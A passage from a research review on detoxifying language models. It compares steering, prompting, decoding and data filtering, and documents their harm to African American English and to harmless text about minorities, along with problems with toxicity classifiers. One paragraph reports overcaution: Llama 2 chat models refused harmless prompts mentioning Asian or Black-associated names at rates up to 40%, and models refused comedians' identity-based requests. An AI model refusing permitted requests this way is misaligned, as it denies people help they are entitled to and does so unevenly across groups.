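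*Right Token, Right Time* tested CLABS's components on Gemma, with continuations of up to 64 tokens and half of the tokens steered. Random steering lowered toxicity by 0.12, compared with 0.15 using only the running average, 0.21 using only the current token, and 0.24 using both. Most of the improvement over random steering therefore came from looking at the current token, and the running average added a little. But the random result is about half the 0.237 in the earlier paper, which used longer continuations and different texts to build the direction. The value of choosing tokens carefully may depend on such details.

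When steering is applied can also matter. Eshraghi and colleagues steered only the first 32 tokens of about nine in ten continuations. Steering these tokens, 27% of the total, lowered toxicity by 0.230, compared with 0.193 when they steered a random 29%. When they steered fewer tokens, steering the opening had no such advantage.

One published example starts with an angry, profane complaint about what has become of a gaming community. With the safety prompt, the model continues by calling the community a "shit show". With CLABS, it complains about people who want attention for their art and stories, but doesn't swear.

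The safety prompt is probably not the best prompt for a base model. It consists of rules, and Huang and colleagues found that example conversations made base Llama 2 models safer than rules did. Eshraghi and colleagues did not test example conversations or combine the prompt with steering. Steering therefore beat a carefully tuned set of rules, but it might not beat the best available prompt. Assistant-style text in the newer models' pretraining data may partly explain why the rules helped at all.

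### The cost on ordinary questions

Eshraghi and colleagues tested how each method affects answers to harmless requests by giving the models 200 instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday questions and tasks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each answer with the unmodified model's answer. A win rate above 50% means the judge preferred the modified model's answers more often. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B when the goal was to reduce toxicity.

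| Method | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | – | 23.0 |
| Safety prompt | 42.4% | 46.3% | 23.5 |
| Steering every token | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| Steering half at random | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| CFP, half of the tokens | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| CLABS, half of the tokens | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |

The prompt hardly affected fluency, but it made the answers less useful. Steering every token reduced both fluency and usefulness. With 200 questions and three runs, chance would typically move a win rate by two points or somewhat more, so the prompt's loss is clear in GPT-5 mini's ratings and borderline in Claude's. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B, where the prompt's win rates were 44.3% and 47.1%. Its perplexity rose from 21.4 to 21.9 with the prompt and to 36.9 when every token was steered.

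The prompt's wording may explain part of its loss. It instructs the model to continue the text, which suits a half-finished sentence but not a question. When asked how the US states got their names, the prompted model wrote that it was "not sure why you think the name of a state is important". The researchers chose the wording because it gave low toxicity, without selecting for good answers.

Oddly, CFP and CLABS produced better answers than the unmodified model. A possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that the toxic direction also captures the style of online arguments, so moving away from it makes a base model more likely to answer a question than to write another forum post.

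The advantage over prompting disappeared when the goal was to make the text fearful or sad. For fear on Gemma, a prompt asking for fearful text had win rates of 50.3% and 48.1%, while CLABS with half the tokens had 44.6% and 46.2%. Steering towards fear can make an answer less relevant to its question, whereas toxicity can usually be removed without changing the subject.

### AxBench and instruction-tuned models

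The best-known comparison of prompting and steering favours prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The task was to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer to an unrelated instruction. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

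$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. If steering is so strong that the text becomes incoherent, the answer scores 0, however often the concept appears.

The prompting baseline, in which another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, scored 0.894 on average. The best steering method, which trains a direction on labelled examples, scored 0.543. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 0.239 and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165, even though Wu and colleagues picked the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept. Prompting also gained the most from the larger model, rising from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model.

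The autoencoders might have done better with better-chosen features. Wu and colleagues used automatic descriptions to match features to concepts, and these tend to capture individual words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features with supervision and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute. But LoRA averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*, well below prompting.

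These scores do not contradict the toxicity results. AxBench measures how well methods add a concept rather than remove one, and its models were trained to follow instructions, which should help prompting more than steering. Prompting a base model lacks this advantage. The toxicity experiments also used ten features selected by comparing toxic with harmless text, while the autoencoder method in *AxBench* used one feature per concept.

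### Where a prompt acts

Like steering, a prompt changes a model's activations, so we can compare its effect on each token with that of steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran responses that models had written under a prompt back through those models, with and without the prompt in front. The difference in activations at each token is the prompt's effect on that token.

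A prompt asking Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to be sycophantic strongly changed the activations at sentence markers and at points where the response could turn towards flattery or away from it, but barely changed them at many other tokens. Ordinary steering changes the activations at every token by the same amount. If a prompt moved the activations of five tokens by 1, 1, 8, 1 and 9, steering with the same average would move each of them by 4, about half as far as the prompt at the two important tokens and four times as far at the others. This could explain why steering every token damages fluency so much more than a prompt does.

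Heyman and Vandeputte then trained steering to imitate the prompt. Their method calculates a separate strength for each token from its activations $a$:

$$a_{\text{new}}=a+\alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot a+b)\,z$$

Training sets the direction $z$ and the values $w$ and $b$ so that the steered activations match those under the prompt. The values $w$ and $b$ determine where the push is strong. The table compares AxBench scores for layer 20 of the two instruction-tuned Gemma models. The scores for the first three methods come from Wu and colleagues.

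| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference between averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained to imitate the prompt, equal push, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained to imitate the prompt, varying push, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

With a varying push, steering beat the prompt on both models, though the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. Most of the improvement over the simple difference came from training the directions and using them in every layer, since an equal push already scored 0.783 and 1.053, and varying it added less than 0.1. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that a model can partly correct an equal push by itself, as the push's effect began to resemble the uneven pattern of a prompt in later layers.

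Imitation was less successful for instructions about format, such as how many sections to write. The best version of the method beat prompting on only one of four models. A single direction seems too simple to represent such instructions. Adding steering to the prompt helped all four models, however. With one version, the share of instructions that Gemma 2 2B followed rose from 66.8% to 83.2%, while the coherence of its text fell slightly.

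All the models in this study were instruction-tuned, and none of the tests involved toxicity. A prompt may act just as unevenly across tokens in a base model, but affect the wrong tokens or push in the wrong direction. Like a prompt, CFP and CLABS leave many tokens alone, but they choose which tokens to steer by how toxic the activations look, not by how uncertain the model is about the next token. Eshraghi and colleagues also tested rules that steer where the model is most uncertain, and these fell furthest behind on small budgets. The model is often uncertain between two harmless words, so the text need not be at risk of turning toxic at those points.

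### Baselines on four older base models

In *Detoxification for LLM*, a Qwen2.5 model rewrites toxic texts, using either a prompt alone or a prompt with contrastive decoding against a small toxic model. GPT2-XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama 2 7B and Falcon-7B then train on the rewritten texts. The paper's results for prompting and contrastive decoding therefore don't show how well either method works when applied to these four models as they generate text.

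The paper also includes DExperts and LM-Steer, two methods that don't further train the main model. The table gives toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations of ToxiGen prompts about the groups that the training texts covered.

| Model | Unmodified | DExperts | LM-Steer | Trained on prompted rewrites | Trained on contrastive rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 48% | 42% | 48% | not stated |
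| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 60% | 75% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 45% | 46% | 25% | 15% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 29% | 39% | 18% | 20% |

Training on prompted rewrites worked far better than DExperts or LM-Steer on the three larger models. This shows that a Qwen2.5 model can rewrite text to be less toxic when prompted, but it doesn't show that a prompt would make OPT-6.7B or Falcon-7B less toxic. GPT2-XL improved much less, but its figure comes from a separate test that used a single rewrite of each text.

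Of the two methods that leave the main model's weights unchanged, DExperts worked better on OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B, and LM-Steer worked better on GPT2-XL. Both substantially reduced fluency. On Falcon-7B, where both worked best, each raised perplexity from 10.7 to about 28.

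## What lower toxicity scores cost and what they miss

Perplexity is an average over a whole body of text, so a small rise can hide serious damage to how a model handles one dialect or subject. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for such damage in GPT-2 Medium. They tested PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments, and an output filter that keeps the least toxic of ten continuations. All four methods used the same Jigsaw dataset of online comments to define toxicity.

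### African American English and the names of groups

The researchers measured perplexity on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and on versions of the same tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. They also collected 1,000 harmless tweets that contain words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. GeDi, at the strongest setting compared, raised that ratio to almost 400.

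The figure of 400 is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size, because GeDi at high strength sharply raises perplexity on any text. Some of the damage also comes from training the methods on comments and then applying them to tweets. But the paired tweets share a meaning and a source, so the switch from comments to tweets cannot alone explain why the damage was greater for one dialect.

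Crowdworkers then compared continuations by GPT-2 with those by its detoxified versions, for 50 prompts in African American English and 50 in White-Aligned English. Every method made the text less toxic. But the detoxified text did worse on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African American English, and workers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often as they did for White-Aligned prompts. For example, one prompt was the start of a tweet about confronting a man who disrespected a woman. GeDi continued the White-Aligned version with a plain remark about what she should wear, and the African American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

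Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the names of these groups are common in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity.

As a made-up example of this in a method like DExperts, suppose that "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of harmless ones, and that the guides have learned little else about the word. The toxic guide then makes it six times as likely as the harmless guide does. At $\alpha=2$, the method divides the word's weight by $6^2 = 36$. If the base model continues "My brother is" with "gay" 10% of the time, the guided model does so about 0.3% of the time, even though the sentence isn't an insult.

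### Scores and human judgement after filtering

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of intervention on a base model with 1.4 billion parameters. First, they removed training documents that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The mildest threshold kept 85% of the documents and the strictest kept 22%. Second, they used an output filter that sampled up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or returned the least toxic if none qualified. Third, they tested PPLM. They also tested several combinations of these interventions.

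| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Mildest training filter | 63% | 28% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter, output filter and PPLM | 8% | 1% |

Human raters then judged 300 continuations for each method they examined, with at least three raters per text. On average, their ratings fell along with the scores, so the improvement is real. But among continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and after strong detoxification most of these high-scoring texts were false alarms. The false alarms include a description of a beer with a hint of fennel (0.90) and an advertisement for lessons in double bass and bassoon (0.95).

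This is partly to be expected from any imperfect classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 80 toxic texts and 20 harmless ones, and a method removes 95% of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones. Of the flagged texts, 4 toxic and 20 harmless ones remain, so a method that lowers the score further has mostly harmless text left to remove.

Much of that text may be about minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of high-scoring continuations. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and the rest unclear.

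The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text in general, to about the level of an unfiltered model a third of its size. The model's loss rose more on sentences about female actors than on sentences about male ones, and more on African American English than on White-Aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model had predicted that text best. These group comparisons come from filtering training data, so Xu and colleagues' results are closer evidence for methods that act during generation.

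The classifier can also exaggerate a difference between dialects. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the unfiltered model had a toxicity probability of 72% for African American English and 59% for White-Aligned English. Human raters gave its continuations nearly equal average toxicity scores, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated only 100 texts per dialect, which is too few to rule out a modest difference.

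Perplexity would not necessarily reveal a bias even if someone measured it separately for each group. Welbl and colleagues prove this for an output filter that keeps sampling until it accepts a text. If the filter accepts even the texts it dislikes with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, then for a document of $n$ tokens

$$\text{rise in loss per token}\le\frac{-\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

If the filter let through only one in 100 million texts about female actors, the model would almost never write about them. Yet for a document of 1,000 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.018 per token and perplexity by less than 2%.

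### Associations that come from the model

Xu and colleagues predicted that controlling a model with prompts would probably cause the same biases, but did not test this. Whether a method causes them may depend on the data used to define toxicity. DExperts, SASA and AurA learn from Jigsaw's labelled comments, and Eshraghi and colleagues built their steering direction from texts in RealToxicityPrompts, which Perspective API had scored. Intervening on the activations instead of the output does not correct those labels.

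Self-debiasing, PREADD and toxification reversal rely instead on what the base model associates with a description of toxicity. Those associations come from web text, which contains prejudices. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that African American English evoked old racial stereotypes in language models more strongly than artificially garbled text did. Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain this, because the garbled text was much harder for the models to predict, with an average perplexity of 882 compared with 339 for African American English.

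Given such an association, subtraction would make the model mention the group less often. If a toxic prefix raises the probability of "Muslim" from 2% to 6% in a harmless sentence, PREADD at $\alpha=-1$ lowers it to about 0.65%. A safety prompt might have a similar effect if the model has learned that text described as respectful rarely mentions certain groups or uses certain dialects.

Topic can also confound the search for toxic neurons. Political conversations are more often toxic than most, so a neuron that responds to politics can look like a toxicity neuron. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) found that toxicity was less concentrated in particular neurons after correcting for topic in two large models. DeStein pairs each toxic text with a polite version on the same subject, which should reduce this problem. The pairing may not help with dialect,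 because a language model asked to rewrite a text respectfully might also turn it into standard English, making dialect part of the steering direction.

No experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to have repeated Xu and colleagues' comparison on a base model using a safety prompt or a recent steering method. Most of the reported side effects are general. *UniDetox*, for example, found that a safety prompt made the output much less varied. The prompt also had a limited effect on OPT-6.7B and failed on the other models tested.

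*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) studies steering in the base models Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B. Its method groups activations from Jigsaw comments into clusters and shifts each token mainly according to the clusters nearest to it. Compared with adding the same difference to every token, this method shifted punctuation and function words less, and shifted words that are unusually common in toxic comments at least as much. If those words include the names of minorities, it shifts those names just as strongly. The study measured toxicity, fluency and repetition, but not the effect on harmless text about minorities.

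Some related results are more encouraging. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) reports that a form of further training reduced toxicity about equally for 13 marginalised groups, though this doesn't show that harmless text about them was preserved equally well. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses activation steering to reduce models' bias against the dialect. In principle, one could combine this correction with steering against toxicity.

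Instruction tuning does not avoid the problem either. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), the original Llama always answered a set of harmless prompts, while Llama 2's chat versions often refused. For prompts with Asian surnames or names associated with Black people, refusal rates ranged from about 7% for the 7B model to 40% for the 70B model. Comedians in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) similarly complained that language models refused to write material from the perspective of someone who shared their identity.

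### Harm that scores low

A text can demean people without using rude words, for instance by hinting at a stereotype that readers will recognise. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, and report that it systematically misses this kind of hate but tends to flag slurs that a group has reclaimed. The API receives only the text, with no information about the speaker, the target or the conversation.

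Makarov's results suggest that this matters for steering. On Gemma, the clustered method left 39% less toxicity than the plain difference at the same strength, as measured by a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments. The clustered method also did better at that strength when scored by a classifier trained on offensive tweets, but not when scored by one trained on ToxiGen, which contains slur-free statements about minorities. On Granite, the results from all three classifiers agreed. Perhaps the extra reduction on Gemma was mostly in open rudeness, though differences between the classifiers' training data could also explain the disagreement.

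Nearly all the experiments with prompts, guides and steering used English. Perspective API covers 18 languages, but not equally well. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A Hindi model could therefore score low without any detoxification. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) studies how detoxification carries over between languages and notes harm to the model's general knowledge. However, it uses further training and does not cover prompts or steering.

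Toxicity scores are less reliable for very short and very long continuations. The standard 20 tokens often give too little context to judge, and a harmless word cut off partway can look like a swear word. When Welbl and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, the unfiltered model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 44% to 37%, and longer texts brought the scores closer to human ratings. But Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation, so the score for a 1,000-token continuation submitted in one piece covers roughly the first tenth.

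The definition of toxicity excludes politely worded harm, such as the false medical advice and disinformation misleading voters that Welbl and colleagues mention. A continuation that calmly recommends a dangerous dose would pass every toxicity test in use. Human raters disagree about some other cases, such as sarcasm, discriminatory political opinions, quoted abuse and rudeness towards Nazis.

### The end of Perspective API

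Perspective API is due to run until the end of 2026, but Jigsaw accepted access requests only until February and offers no help with moving to another service. No single replacement has emerged. On the support forum for Discourse, an online community platform, users of the Perspective plugin are advised to switch to a general language model. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) scores its outputs with PolyGuard. OpenAI has a free moderation service, but Hartmann and colleagues warn that its underlying model can change without notice, as Perspective API's did. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have fixed, downloadable weights, but take their definition of harm from a prompt, so two papers can use the same model and measure different things.

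The replacements also have biases. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery et al., 2024) found bias against African American English expressions in Perspective API and Detoxify. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested three guard models on web sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. Llama Guard marked as unsafe 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard marked 68.3% and 43.6%. Two students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary text is probably lower.

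Changing the classifier can change which method or model looks best. The three guard models often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard and the other two. Even updates to one classifier can reorder a ranking. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in the HELM benchmark, which was less than a year old, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd.

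Rescoring only the continuations introduces another error. If researchers keep the old labels for the prompts, the toxic group still includes many prompts that the newer version of the scorer rates as harmless. Models then look safer on toxic prompts than they would if the same version scored both prompts and continuations.

Researchers can use the archived Perspective API scores to check how closely another classifier matches Perspective on the same texts, but the archive has no scores for methods invented after the API closed. To compare a new method with older ones, researchers will have to score the outputs of all of them with the same fixed classifier. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers calibrated against those labels.
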